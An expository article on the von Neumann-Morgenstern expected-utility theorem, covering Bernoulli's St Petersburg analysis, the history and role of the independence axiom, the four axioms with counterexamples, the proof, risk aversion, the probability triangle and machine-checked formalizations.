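# The von Neumann-Morgenstern expected-utility theorem and the role of probability in instrumental rationality

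## Lotteries, preferences and means to ends

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices relate to its beliefs and desires. It concerns choices whose results depend on chance. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, one can assign each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Conversely, any agent whose preferences fit such a numbering meets the conditions. Economists base much of their modelling of risky choice on this result, and many philosophers treat the averaging rule as part of rational choice. It is harder to say whether the theorem supports the philosophers' view.

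A woman has a ticket for a concert across town. The bus always gets her there twenty minutes late. The train gets her there on time nine evenings out of ten, but on the other evening it breaks down and she misses the whole concert. Which she should take depends on how much worse it is for her to miss the whole concert than to miss the opening, and it seems to depend on the one-in-ten chance of a breakdown as well.

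Her problem is one of *instrumental rationality*, which means choosing suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. An *outcome* is a description of how things turn out that includes everything she cares about. Here there are three: she hears the whole concert, misses the opening, or hears nothing. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes, with the probabilities given. The train is a lottery with probability 0.9 on hearing everything and 0.1 on hearing nothing. The bus is also a lottery, with all the probability on a single outcome.

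A *mixture* of lotteries $A$ and $B$, written $pA + (1-p)B$, is a lottery that yields $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise. If she tosses a fair coin to decide between bus and train, she has a 0.5 chance of missing the opening, a 0.45 chance of hearing everything and a 0.05 chance of hearing nothing. The plus sign adds weighted probabilities rather than goods, since she makes only one of the two journeys.

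Her *preference relation* ranks lotteries by "at least as good as". If she ranks $A$ at least as good as $B$ and $B$ at least as good as $A$, she is indifferent between them; if only the first holds, she strictly prefers $A$. Economists often use "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), use it to mean a judgement about which option is better, and take that judgement to explain the choice. The two can differ because a person forced to choose will choose something even if she has no view about which option is better.

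If a lottery pays amounts of money $x_1, x_2, \dots$ with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, its *expected value* is the weighted average $\sum_i p_i x_i$. If $u$ assigns each outcome a number for how good the agent considers it, the lottery's *expected utility* is the weighted average $\sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$. If hearing the whole concert has a utility of 1 and hearing nothing has a utility of 0, the train has an expected utility of 0.9. Someone who maximizes expected utility then takes the bus only if arriving twenty minutes late has a utility above 0.9 for her.

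### The St Petersburg game

Expected value is the older of the two rules. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), Daniel Bernoulli reported that mathematicians generally agreed on using it to measure gambles, then argued that they should abandon it. He imagined a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket that will pay either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000 and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. If both judgments are right, no rule based only on the sums of money and their probabilities can be correct for everyone.

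His paper was prompted by a problem that his cousin Nicolaus Bernoulli had put to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in 1713. Nicolaus's version used a die, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, and Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, simplified it to a coin in 1728. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if heads comes on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, doubling each time.

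| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize in ducats | Contribution to expected prize | Contribution to expected log₂ of prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 1/2 | 2/8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8 | 1/2 | 3/16 |
| *n* | 1/2ⁿ | 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 1/2 | (*n* − 1)/2ⁿ |
| Total | 1 | | infinite | 1 |

Every row adds half a ducat to the expected prize, and there are infinitely many rows, so the expected value is infinite. Under the old rule, Paul should pay any finite sum for a chance to play. Yet Nicolaus observed that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell the chance for twenty ducats. This makes sense because Paul wins more than twenty only if the first five tosses all land tails, which has a probability of 1/32.

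Bernoulli's answer was that people should value money by the utility it brings them, and that a small gain brings less utility the more one already has. He made this exact by supposing that the utility of a tiny gain $dx$ is inversely proportional to the wealth $x$ already in hand:

$$du = b\,\frac{dx}{x}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u(x) = b \log x + \text{constant}.$$

On this hypothesis, going from 100 ducats to 200 is worth exactly as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The last column of the table shows the effect on the game for someone who owns nothing else. From each row to the next, the prize doubles but its base-2 logarithm rises by only one, while the probability halves, so the probability-weighted sum of the logarithms converges. The sum is 1, which is the base-2 logarithm of two ducats. If Paul owns nothing else, he should therefore value the game at exactly two ducats.

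For a Paul who starts with $a$ ducats, the game is as good as a sure gain $D$, where

$$\log(a + D) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{2^n} \log\left(a + 2^{\,n-1}\right).$$

Bernoulli calculated this as about three ducats for a man with ten, four for a man with a hundred and six for a man with a thousand. By the same rule, someone holding the poor man's ticket should accept the 9,000 ducats if his fortune is less than 40,500 ducats and keep the ticket if it is more.

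Bernoulli also used the rule to explain insurance. A Petersburg merchant expects goods from Amsterdam that he can sell for 10,000 rubles. Five ships in a hundred sink on that route, so his expected loss is 500 rubles, and the cheapest insurance costs 800. By Bernoulli's calculation, the merchant should buy it if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and an insurer should offer it at that price only if he has at least about 14,243. A poor merchant and a rich insurer can thus both gain from a contract that gives the merchant an expected loss of 300 rubles.

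Bernoulli averaged the utilities of outcomes instead of their monetary values, but he did not argue that the value of a gamble should be the probability-weighted mean of those utilities. His paper adopts this principle with the words "let us use this as a fundamental rule". In support, he offered the fit between his results and experience.

That fit is weak evidence for averaging in particular. Cramer, in a letter that Bernoulli reprinted, had tried treating all sums above $2^{24}$ ducats as equally good, which made the game worth 13 ducats, and then tried the square root of money instead of the logarithm, which made it worth about 2.9. A person could also average plain ducats but ignore every outcome with a probability below one in a thousand. Only the first nine tosses would then count, and the game would be worth 4.5 ducats without any curved utility. All of these values are well below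 twenty, so reasonable people's reluctance to pay twenty doesn't show which rule is right, or whether the right rule weights even very improbable outcomes by their probabilities.

The familiar long-run defence of averages doesn't apply to the woman with the concert ticket, because she is going only once. A casino has reason to attend to expected value because, over many thousands of small bets, its winnings per bet will almost certainly be close to it. If the woman ought to weight her outcomes by 0.9 and 0.1, it must be for a different reason.

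### Numbers that describe a ranking

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with a ranking of lotteries and asked when utilities exist that reproduce it, whereas Bernoulli had started with the utility of money and worked out how to rank gambles. The HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* describes the resulting theory as "formally identical" to Bernoulli's, with a somewhat different interpretation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a *representation theorem*, which proves that preferences obey certain conditions, or axioms, if and only if a certain numerical rule can describe them.

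A much simpler representation theorem shows how such results work. Suppose there are finitely many options, none involving chance. An agent's preferences over them are complete if, for any two, one is at least as good as the other. They are transitive if $A$ is at least as good as $C$ whenever $A$ is at least as good as $B$ and $B$ is at least as good as $C$. Preferences with both properties have a matching utility function, one that gives $A$ at least as high a number as $B$ exactly when $A$ is at least as good as $B$. One such function assigns each option the number of options it is at least as good as. If $A$ is at least as good as $B$, then by transitivity $A$ is at least as good as everything that $B$ is at least as good as, so $A$'s number is no lower. If it isn't, then by completeness $B$ is strictly better, so $B$'s count includes everything in $A$'s count plus $B$ itself, which $A$'s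 count leaves out, and $B$'s number is higher. Conversely, any preferences that match a utility function are complete and transitive, because the ordering of numbers is.

Anyone with complete and transitive preferences over a handful of holidays "maximizes utility", even if she has never assigned a number to a holiday. The utility function describes her ranking. It need not correspond to anything in her head, and it is not the reason she ranks the options as she does.

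The numbers in this simple theorem are also *ordinal*, meaning that only their order carries information, so their averages are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two coin-toss gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 preserves the order of the four outcomes, so the new numbers represent the ranking just as well, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5 against 3.

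To average sensibly, one needs an *interval scale*, on which differences can be compared, as they can with temperature in Celsius. The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed using lotteries to construct one. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. The two scales are related by $u' = 4u + 1$, much as Fahrenheit is related to Celsius. Only the zero and the unit are free choices.

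Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, the numbers can't be used to compare people. Two travellers can share this whole ranking, including the lotteries, even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other just dislikes it less than the alternatives.

Setting Bangkok at 0.75 only records the traveller's first comparison, and doesn't show whether she values lotteries by their expected utility. Suppose she is now offered an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. The expected utility of this lottery is half of 0.75, or 3/8, so if expected utility describes her preferences, she must be indifferent between it and a 3/8 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. But people can settle on 3/4 in the first comparison and reject 3/8 in the second without making an arithmetic mistake. Von Neumann and Morgenstern identified the conditions under which a single assignment of numbers correctly represents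 every such comparison.

Bernoulli did not explain why an agent should average utilities by probability, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem answers this only indirectly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are numbers constructed so that ranking lotteries by their probability-weighted average utility reproduces the agent's own ranking. They need not measure satisfaction or anything else Bernoulli had in mind. The reason to average therefore depends on the reason to have preferences that obey the axioms, which the theorem does not provide.

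### An axiom nobody had written down

The theory first appeared in 1944 in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the book that founded game theory. The proof followed in 1947, in an appendix to the second edition. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) traces the core of the result to papers on generalized averages that Mitio Nagumo and Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1930.

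By the late 1940s several people had noticed that anyone who maximizes expected utility must satisfy a condition now known as independence. Roughly, it says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred. The step from 3/4 to 3/8 is an example. If Bangkok is exactly as good as the 3/4 lottery, one may replace Bangkok with that lottery inside a larger gamble, and the chance of Cardiff becomes half of 3/4. But the book did not list independence among its axioms, and readers were puzzled about how the proof could be valid without it.

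Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed independence implicitly. They applied mixing to "utilities", by which they meant, in effect, whole classes of equally good lotteries, rather than to individual lotteries. Mixing two classes makes sense only if it makes no difference which member of each class goes into the mixture, and that assumption is independence. They compared it to adding masses. If two stones have the same mass, either can replace the other on a loaded scale without changing the total. Experiment has put this beyond dispute for stones. Fishburn and Wakker point out that the corresponding claim about lotteries has no such experimental support, and that research on how people handle risk gives ample evidence against it. They judge the original mathematics correct but the starting point unfortunate, since people actually face lotteries, not classes of them.

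Norman Dalkey had worked most of this out by 1949, in a paper that went largely unnoticed. The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash published the first statements of the condition in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*; neither claimed it as his own idea. In 1952 Edmond Malinvaud published an explanation of how the book had assumed it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged the discussion in the preface to their third edition, in 1953, but did not add the axiom.

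Meanwhile, the economist Paul Samuelson and the statistician Leonard Savage were arguing about the independence axiom by letter. Samuelson convinced Savage that expected utility requires the full axiom, contrary to a claim in a paper Savage had written with Milton Friedman. Savage persuaded Samuelson that a rational person should satisfy the axiom, at first with a book-making argument. In such an argument, a bookmaker offers a person bets that she finds acceptable individually but that together lose her money whatever happens. Samuelson later came to prefer the argument that the prizes in a lottery can't complement each other as a left shoe and a right shoe do, because a person receives only one of the prizes.

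Arguments in Savage's style have since become the standard defense of the axioms, and they rely on two notions of loss. A *dominated strategy* is a plan that, whatever happens, does worse by the agent's own preferences than another available plan. A *money pump* is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something it likes less than what it started with. In the textbook example, an agent finds $B$ at least as good as $A$ and $C$ at least as good as $B$, yet strictly prefers $A$ to $C$. It swaps $A$ for $B$, swaps $B$ for $C$, and then pays a small sum to get $A$ back.

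## The four axioms and the proof

A lottery over a finite set of outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is a list of nonnegative probabilities $(p_1, \dots, p_n)$ that add up to 1. A single outcome counts as the lottery that gives it probability 1. The mixture $pA + (1-p)B$ of two lotteries $A$ and $B$ is their entry-by-entry average, with weight $p$ on $A$'s entries and $1-p$ on $B$'s.

The HET Website gives an example in which a fair coin decides which of two lotteries an agent plays. The first pays 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second pays 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Her chance of getting 2 is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, and the whole gamble pays 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.25, 0.15, 0.4 and 0.2.

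The theorem's preference relation ranks lists of probabilities, so it can't represent an agent who cares whether she faces a coin toss followed by a draw or a single draw with the same overall probabilities. Some textbooks treat the equivalence of these gambles as an extra axiom about preference, the "reduction of compound lotteries", but it follows by arithmetic once lotteries are defined as probability distributions. Parsert and Kaliszyk's *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2026) derives it as a lemma about distributions that doesn't mention preference. A computer checked every inference in their proof.

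The theorem's probabilities are classical in the sense that chances at successive stages multiply, chances of getting the same prize by different routes add, and the agent takes the results as given. The theory covers someone who enjoys the suspense of a two-stage draw only if the suspense counts as part of the outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought that their framework could not accommodate a "specific utility of gambling" without contradiction.

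### The axioms, and rules that break them

The notation $A \succsim B$ means "$A$ is at least as good as $B$", $A \succ B$ means strict preference and $A \sim B$ means indifference. The axioms apply to all lotteries $A$, $B$ and $C$.

| Axiom | Condition | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$ | Rank one lottery above another only if two people agree |
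| Transitivity | If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$ | Ignore small differences |
| Continuity | If $A \succ B \succ C$, then $B \sim pA + (1-p)C$ for some $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 | Give survival strict priority over money |
| Independence | $A \succsim B$ if and only if $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$, for every $p$ with $0 < p \le 1$ | Rank by mean minus variance |

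A couple's shared preferences can violate completeness if they count one trip as at least as good as another only when it gives each of them at least as high an expected utility. If he prefers the sea and she prefers the mountains, neither trip is at least as good as the other. In his notes for an MIT economics course, *Expected Utility* (2015), Denti credits Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) with characterizing preferences of this form. A set of utility functions represents them, and $A$ is at least as good as $B$ exactly when every function in the set gives $A$ at least as high an expected utility. An agent with such preferences still weights outcomes by their probabilities, but lacks a single utility scale on which to do so.

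Suppose someone ranks lotteries by expected money but is indifferent between any two that differ by a dollar or less. She finds \$0.80 as good as nothing and \$1.60 as good as \$0.80, yet she prefers \$1.60 to nothing, so her preferences are not transitive. Denti points out that if transitivity did hold, a person who is indifferent between any two sums that are close enough together, however small the threshold, would have to be indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars. Her rule also violates independence. She prefers \$1.60 to nothing, but she is indifferent between nothing and a coin toss between \$1.60 and nothing, because the toss has an expected value of only \$0.80.

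Giving one goal strict priority over another violates continuity but no other axiom. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries first by the chance of survival and uses expected money only to break ties. Surviving with \$100 is better than surviving with nothing, which is better than death. Continuity requires some gamble between the \$100 and death that is exactly as good as surviving with nothing. But every such gamble carries some risk of death, so it is worse, even if the risk is one in a trillion. The proof doesn't depend on whether the defect is in the agent or in the axiom, which is a question about very small probabilities.

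Scoring each lottery by its mean minus its variance violates independence but satisfies the other three axioms. The rule comes from finance, where investors often like a high average return and dislike variability. An agent who uses it prefers a sure \$4, which scores 4, to a sure \$0, which scores 0. Independence then requires her to prefer an equal mixture of \$4 and \$0 to an equal mixture of \$0 and \$0, which is a sure \$0. But the first mixture is a coin toss with a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores −2 and she prefers the sure \$0. Her ranking is still complete and transitive because it follows a numerical score, and it is continuous because the score changes smoothly with the probabilities.

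The independence axiom has to run both ways. An agent might find every lottery with some chance of a prize equally good, however small the chance, and strictly prefer all of them to having no chance. If $A$ is at least as good as $B$ for him, mixing each with a third lottery never reverses that, and he satisfies continuity trivially because he has only two grades of lottery. But he strictly prefers the prize to no prize, yet finds them equally good once each is mixed half and half with the prize. Only the "if" half of the axiom, which requires him to rank the original lotteries as he ranks their mixtures, excludes him.

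Also, $p$ must be above 0. At $p = 0$ both mixtures equal $C$, so the "if" half would make every lottery at least as good as every other. The version on the HET Website allows $p = 0$, which is surely a slip.

Authors also state continuity in different ways. The HET Website, following the economist N. E. Jensen (1967), requires that whenever $A \succ B \succ C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is strictly better than $B$ and another is strictly worse. Denti uses a third version, in which the set of mixing probabilities that make a mixture at least as good as $B$ is closed, and so is the set that make it no better than $B$. The theorem holds whichever version is used. According to *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021), the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor proved in 1953 that the closed-set version, together with the other three axioms, guarantees a utility function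 that is linear in mixtures. Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1947) and Jensen proved the same for Jensen's version.

### The proof

By completeness and transitivity, a finite set of outcomes has a best member $b$ and a worst member $w$. If $b \sim w$, all outcomes are equally good, so by independence all lotteries are equally good, and any constant utility function represents the agent's preferences. Suppose instead that $b \succ w$. Let $M(\alpha)$ be the lottery that yields $b$ with probability $\alpha$ and $w$ otherwise. These two-outcome lotteries provide a scale for measuring every other lottery.

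A ruler needs its marks in order, so the first thing to prove is that a higher chance of $b$ is always better. Let $\alpha > \beta$. Mix $b$ and $w$ each with $w$, putting weight $\alpha$ on the part that differs. Independence gives

$$M(\alpha) = \alpha b + (1-\alpha) w \;\succ\; \alpha w + (1-\alpha) w = w.$$

So $M(\alpha)$ beats $w$. Now mix each of those two with $M(\alpha)$:

$$M(\alpha) = \tfrac{\beta}{\alpha} M(\alpha) + \left(1 - \tfrac{\beta}{\alpha}\right) M(\alpha) \;\succ\; \tfrac{\beta}{\alpha} M(\alpha) + \left(1 - \tfrac{\beta}{\alpha}\right) w = M(\beta).$$

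The last equality holds because the chance of $b$ in that compound lottery is $\frac{\beta}{\alpha} \times \alpha = \beta$. For example, if a lottery gives a 0.8 chance of the best outcome, replacing it with the worst outcome one time in four reduces that chance to 0.6, and each such replacement makes the agent worse off.

Next, each outcome needs its place on the ruler. Set $u(x) = 1$ for any outcome as good as $b$ and $u(x) = 0$ for any as bad as $w$. For an outcome strictly between them, continuity supplies a number $u(x)$ such that

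$$x \sim M(u(x)).$$

There is only one such number, because two different ones would give two lotteries that are both exactly as good as $x$, although one is strictly better than the other. Proving that the number exists takes slightly more work with Denti's closed-set version of continuity. One set contains the chances of $b$ that give a lottery at least as good as $x$, and another contains those that give a lottery no better than $x$. By completeness, the two sets cover the whole interval from 0 to 1. Both are closed and non-empty, and an interval can't be split into two non-overlapping sets of that kind, so they share a point. The lottery at that point is exactly as good as $x$.

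Now take any lottery $L = p_1 x_1 + \dots + p_n x_n$. One can regard it as a mixture of $x_1$, with weight $p_1$, and a lottery over everything else. Since $x_1 \sim M(u(x_1))$, independence permits replacing $x_1$ by $M(u(x_1))$ and leaving the rest alone, and the result is exactly as good as $L$. Doing the same for each outcome in turn, and using transitivity to link the results, gives

$$L \;\sim\; p_1 M(u(x_1)) + \dots + p_n M(u(x_n)).$$

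The lottery on the right can end only in $b$ or $w$. Its chance of ending in $b$ is $p_1 u(x_1) + \dots + p_n u(x_n)$, because one reaches $b$ through the $i$-th branch with probability $p_i \times u(x_i)$. Call this sum $U(L)$. Then

$$L \;\sim\; M(U(L)), \qquad U(L) = \sum_{i=1}^n p_i\, u(x_i).$$

This step makes preference linear in probability. Until now, the proof has established only how the agent ranks single outcomes and chances of the best one. Independence allows $x_i$ to be replaced by its equally good lottery inside any gamble, whatever the probability of $x_i$ and the other prizes. The arithmetic of compound lotteries then multiplies each $p_i$ by $u(x_i)$ and adds the products. The traveller who is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, but not between an even chance of Bangkok and a 3/8 chance of Cardiff, accepts the proof up to this substitution but rejects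 the substitution itself.

Each lottery is exactly as good as a point on the ruler, and higher points are better, so $L$ is at least as good as $L'$ exactly when $U(L) \ge U(L')$. This proves that preferences satisfying the axioms rank lotteries by expected utility.

Conversely, an agent who ranks lotteries by $U(L) = \sum_i p_i u(x_i)$ satisfies all four axioms. The ranking is complete and transitive because the order of the real numbers is. Independence follows from $U(pA + (1-p)C) = pU(A) + (1-p)U(C)$ by cancelling the common term. Continuity holds because, when $A \succ B \succ C$, setting $p = \frac{U(B)-U(C)}{U(A)-U(C)}$ makes the agent indifferent between $B$ and $pA + (1-p)C$.

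So an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries by expected utility under some assignment of utilities. Any reason to average utilities must come mostly from the independence axiom, because the substitution step in the proof relies on it.

### A holiday, a dinner or nothing

Suppose an agent likes a holiday best, then a dinner, then nothing, and is indifferent between the dinner and a 0.6 chance of the holiday (otherwise nothing). Her utilities are 1, 0.6 and 0. She should therefore take a 0.9 chance of the dinner, with an expected utility of 0.54, over a half chance of the holiday, with an expected utility of 0.5.

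The 0.5 chance of the holiday scores 0.5, and the 0.9 chance of the dinner scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so she should take the chance of the dinner. In the proof, the 0.54 is a chance of the holiday. She values the dinner as much as a 0.6 chance of the holiday, so a 0.9 chance of the dinner is as good to her as a 0.54 chance of the holiday, which is better than a 0.5 chance. If the chance of the dinner fell to 0.8, its score would fall to 0.48 and she should take the chance of the holiday instead. The two options are equally good when the chance of the dinner is 5/6.

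The same calculation works for lotteries with all three prizes. A lottery with a 0.3 chance of the holiday, a 0.5 chance of the dinner and a 0.2 chance of nothing has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, so it is as good for her as a sure dinner. Although she never compared the two directly, the axioms and her one answer about the dinner determine how she ranks them, along with every other pair of lotteries over these three outcomes.

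### What the numbers mean

The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends of the scale was arbitrary, as it was for the traveller. If $u$ represents an agent's preferences by expected utility, so does $au + c$ for any $a > 0$ and any $c$, a change that mathematicians call a positive affine transformation. Nothing else does. Suppose $v$ is another function whose expected value represents the same preferences. Since $x \sim M(u(x))$, the expected value of $v$ must be the same on both sides:

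$$v(x) = u(x)\,v(b) + (1 - u(x))\,v(w) = \left[v(b) - v(w)\right] u(x) + v(w).$$

The bracket is positive because $b$ is better than $w$, so $v$ is $u$ with a new unit and a new zero.

The facts about an agent's utilities are the ratios of differences between them, because these ratios stay the same under such changes. With $a = 50$ and $c = 20$, the holiday, the dinner and nothing have utilities of 70, 50 and 20. The step from nothing to the dinner is now 30 and the step from nothing to the holiday is 50, so the ratio is still 0.6. This means that getting the dinner instead of nothing is worth a 0.6 chance of getting the holiday instead of nothing. The ratio of the utilities themselves has changed from 0.6 to 5/7, so it makes no sense to describe the dinner as 60 percent as good as the holiday.

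The 0.6 also doesn't measure how much she would enjoy the dinner. One woman may give that answer because she would enjoy the dinner more than half as much as the holiday. Another may enjoy it much less than half as much, but dislike the risk of getting nothing. They have the same preferences over these lotteries, so they have the same von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

The uniqueness result also depends on the condition that $v$ represent the preferences *by its expected value*. Without that condition, many other descriptions fit the preferences. For example, we could give the holiday, the dinner and nothing the values 1, 0.36 and 0, the squares of the old utilities, and score each lottery by averaging the square roots of these values and squaring the result. The half chance of the holiday then scores 0.25 and the 0.9 chance of the dinner 0.2916. This method always ranks lotteries in the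 same order as before, because each new score is the square of the old one. An agent who reasoned this way would not be averaging the values of her outcomes, but she would make the same choices between lotteries as an agent who averaged the old utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate."

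### Risk aversion

When the outcomes are sums of money, one can plot utility against money, and the shape of the curve has a meaning. Call an agent risk-averse if she always finds the expected value of a lottery, paid for certain, at least as good as the lottery itself. For a lottery that pays $x$ with probability $p$ and $y$ otherwise, this amounts to

$$u(px + (1-p)y) \;\ge\; p\,u(x) + (1-p)\,u(y).$$

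That is the definition of a concave function, one whose graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. Jensen's inequality extends the result from two-prize lotteries to lotteries with more prizes. An agent who maximizes expected utility is therefore risk-averse exactly when her utility for money is concave. If her utility curve is convex, meaning that it bends upward, she is risk-seeking.

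Suppose an agent with utility function $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$ is offered a coin toss between \$100 and nothing. Her expected utility is half of 10, or 5, which is also the utility of a sure \$25, so she would accept \$25 in place of a gamble with an expected value of \$50. With $u(x) = x^2$, she would refuse any sure amount below about \$70.70.

The theory allows an agent to be risk-averse about dollars, because her utility may rise more slowly than the dollar amount, but not about utility itself. If she preferred a sure outcome with a utility of 0.6 to a gamble with a 0.6 chance of a utility of 1 and a 0.4 chance of a utility of 0, the sure outcome's utility would have been assigned wrongly. Bernoulli's merchant insures his cargo because of the curve of his utility for rubles, and he weights the 5 percent chance of shipwreck as exactly 0.05. People who are reluctant to gamble for some other reason,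 such as a special concern about the worst case, violate the independence axiom if that concern can't be part of the outcomes.

### The probability triangle

With three outcomes, each lottery can be drawn as a point in a right-angled triangle, which economists call the Marschak-Machina triangle. The horizontal axis shows the chance of the worst outcome, and the vertical axis shows the chance of the best. The chance of the middle outcome is whatever is left over. For the holiday, the dinner and nothing, the corner at the origin is a sure dinner, the top corner is a sure holiday and the right-hand corner is nothing for certain. A mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between them.

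Expected utility divides the triangle into lines of equally good lotteries. Write $p_h$ for the chance of the holiday and $p_n$ for the chance of nothing. A lottery scores $p_h + 0.6(1 - p_h - p_n)$, and setting this equal to a constant $k$ gives

$$p_h = 1.5\, p_n + \frac{k - 0.6}{0.4}.$$

For every value of $k$, this is a straight line with a slope of 1.5. Anywhere in the triangle, then, the agent needs an extra 0.15 chance of the holiday to accept an extra 0.1 chance of nothing. The origin represents a sure dinner, and the line through it also passes through the three-prize gamble above, at (0.2, 0.3), and a 0.6 chance of the holiday with nothing otherwise, at (0.4, 0.6). The agent is therefore indifferent between all three. If the dinner's utility were 0.8, the slope would be 4. An agent with steeper lines needs a larger increase in the chance of the holiday to accept the same added risk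 of nothing.

The independence axiom explains why the indifference lines in this picture are straight and parallel. They are straight because, if $A \sim B$, independence makes any mixture of the two as good as either. They are parallel because mixing $A$ and $B$ with a third lottery $C$ in the same proportion shrinks the segment between them toward $C$ without changing its direction, and by independence the ends of the shorter segment are still equally good.

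The rules that break the axioms look different here. For three sums of money, ranking by mean minus variance produces arcs of parabolas. Putting survival ahead of money produces no lines, because no two different lotteries over death, \$0 and \$100 are equally good. The couple who must agree have two sets of lines with different slopes, and the lotteries at least as good as a given one fill the wedge above both lines through it.

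### Beyond finitely many outcomes

The proof used a best and a worst outcome, but any two lotteries can replace them if one is better than the other. The better lottery gets a utility of 1 and the worse a utility of 0, and everything else is measured against those. The HET Website gives the rules for outcomes that fall outside this range. Suppose a holiday has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0. If the holiday is as good as a 0.25 chance of a cruise with nothing otherwise, the cruise has a utility of 1/0.25 = 4. If nothing is as good as a 0.75 chance of the holiday combined with a 0.25 chance of a bout of flu, the flu has a utility of −3. Two fixed points determine the whole scale, so measurements made over different ranges agree wherever they overlap. The proof therefore covers any number of possible outcomes, provided that each lottery has only finitely many prizes, which excludes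 the St Petersburg game.

In their 1953 paper, Herstein and Milnor took away even the lotteries. They worked with what they called a mixture set, which can be any set of objects with an operation for mixing two of them in a given proportion. The operation has to obey three laws: mixing $x$ with $y$ in the proportion 1 to 0 gives back $x$, the order of the two doesn't matter, and a mixture of a mixture reduces in the usual way, so that

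$$\lambda\left[\mu x + (1-\mu) y\right] + (1-\lambda)y = \lambda\mu\, x + (1 - \lambda\mu)\, y.$$

Herstein and Milnor also used a much weaker independence axiom. They assumed only that if $x \sim y$, then a half-and-half mixture of $x$ with $z$ is as good as a half-and-half mixture of $y$ with $z$. From this, together with completeness, transitivity and closed-set continuity, they derived a utility function that is linear with respect to mixing. Denti notes that the weaker axiom makes the proof much harder. Their theorem also applies beyond convex sets in linear spaces. *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (2018) describes a mixture set that does not correspond to any such convex set, with preferences on it that meet all of Herstein and Milnor's conditions.

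Their version shows where the weighting by probability comes from. Take a coin toss between \$0 and \$100, and a sure \$50. Mixing their probabilities half and half gives a lottery that pays \$0, \$50 or \$100 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. One could instead average the payments rank by rank, which gives a coin toss between \$25 and \$75. This second way of mixing obeys the same three laws. If independence holds for it, the theorem gives a utility that is linear in payments and need not be linear in probabilities. The economist Menahem Yaari built a rival theory of risk on this basis in 1987. The theorem applies equally to both kinds of mixing, so expected utility follows only if one applies the independence axiom to mixtures of probabilities.

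### Machine-checked proofs

Textbook proofs of the theorem are short enough to check by hand, but the slip about $p = 0$ suggests that boundary cases are easy to get wrong. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a theorem only if every inference follows by explicit rules. Parsert and Kaliszyk published a proof in one such system, Isabelle/HOL, as *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018). It proves both directions of the theorem for finite sets of outcomes. In *Towards Formal Foundations for Game Theory*, they report that the proof runs to almost 2,400 lines, with more than 120 lemmas.

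They introduced each assumption only when the proof needed it, which shows which results depend on which assumptions. For example, proving that a higher chance of the better outcome is better requires only the ordering axioms and independence, not finiteness or continuity. They also had to prove that substitution works on either side of a mixture, a fact so obvious on paper that they had never seen anyone mention it.

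A machine check guarantees that the conclusion follows from the axioms as typed, but not that those are the axioms the author meant. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, reports a proof of the existence and uniqueness of utilities in Lean 4, another proof assistant. He uses a version of continuity like Jensen's and considers it more precise than the textbook one. As printed in May 2025, in both the text and the Lean code, this version covers any $A \succsim B \succsim C$ with $A \succ C$ and requires a mixture of $A$ and $C$ strictly better than $B$.

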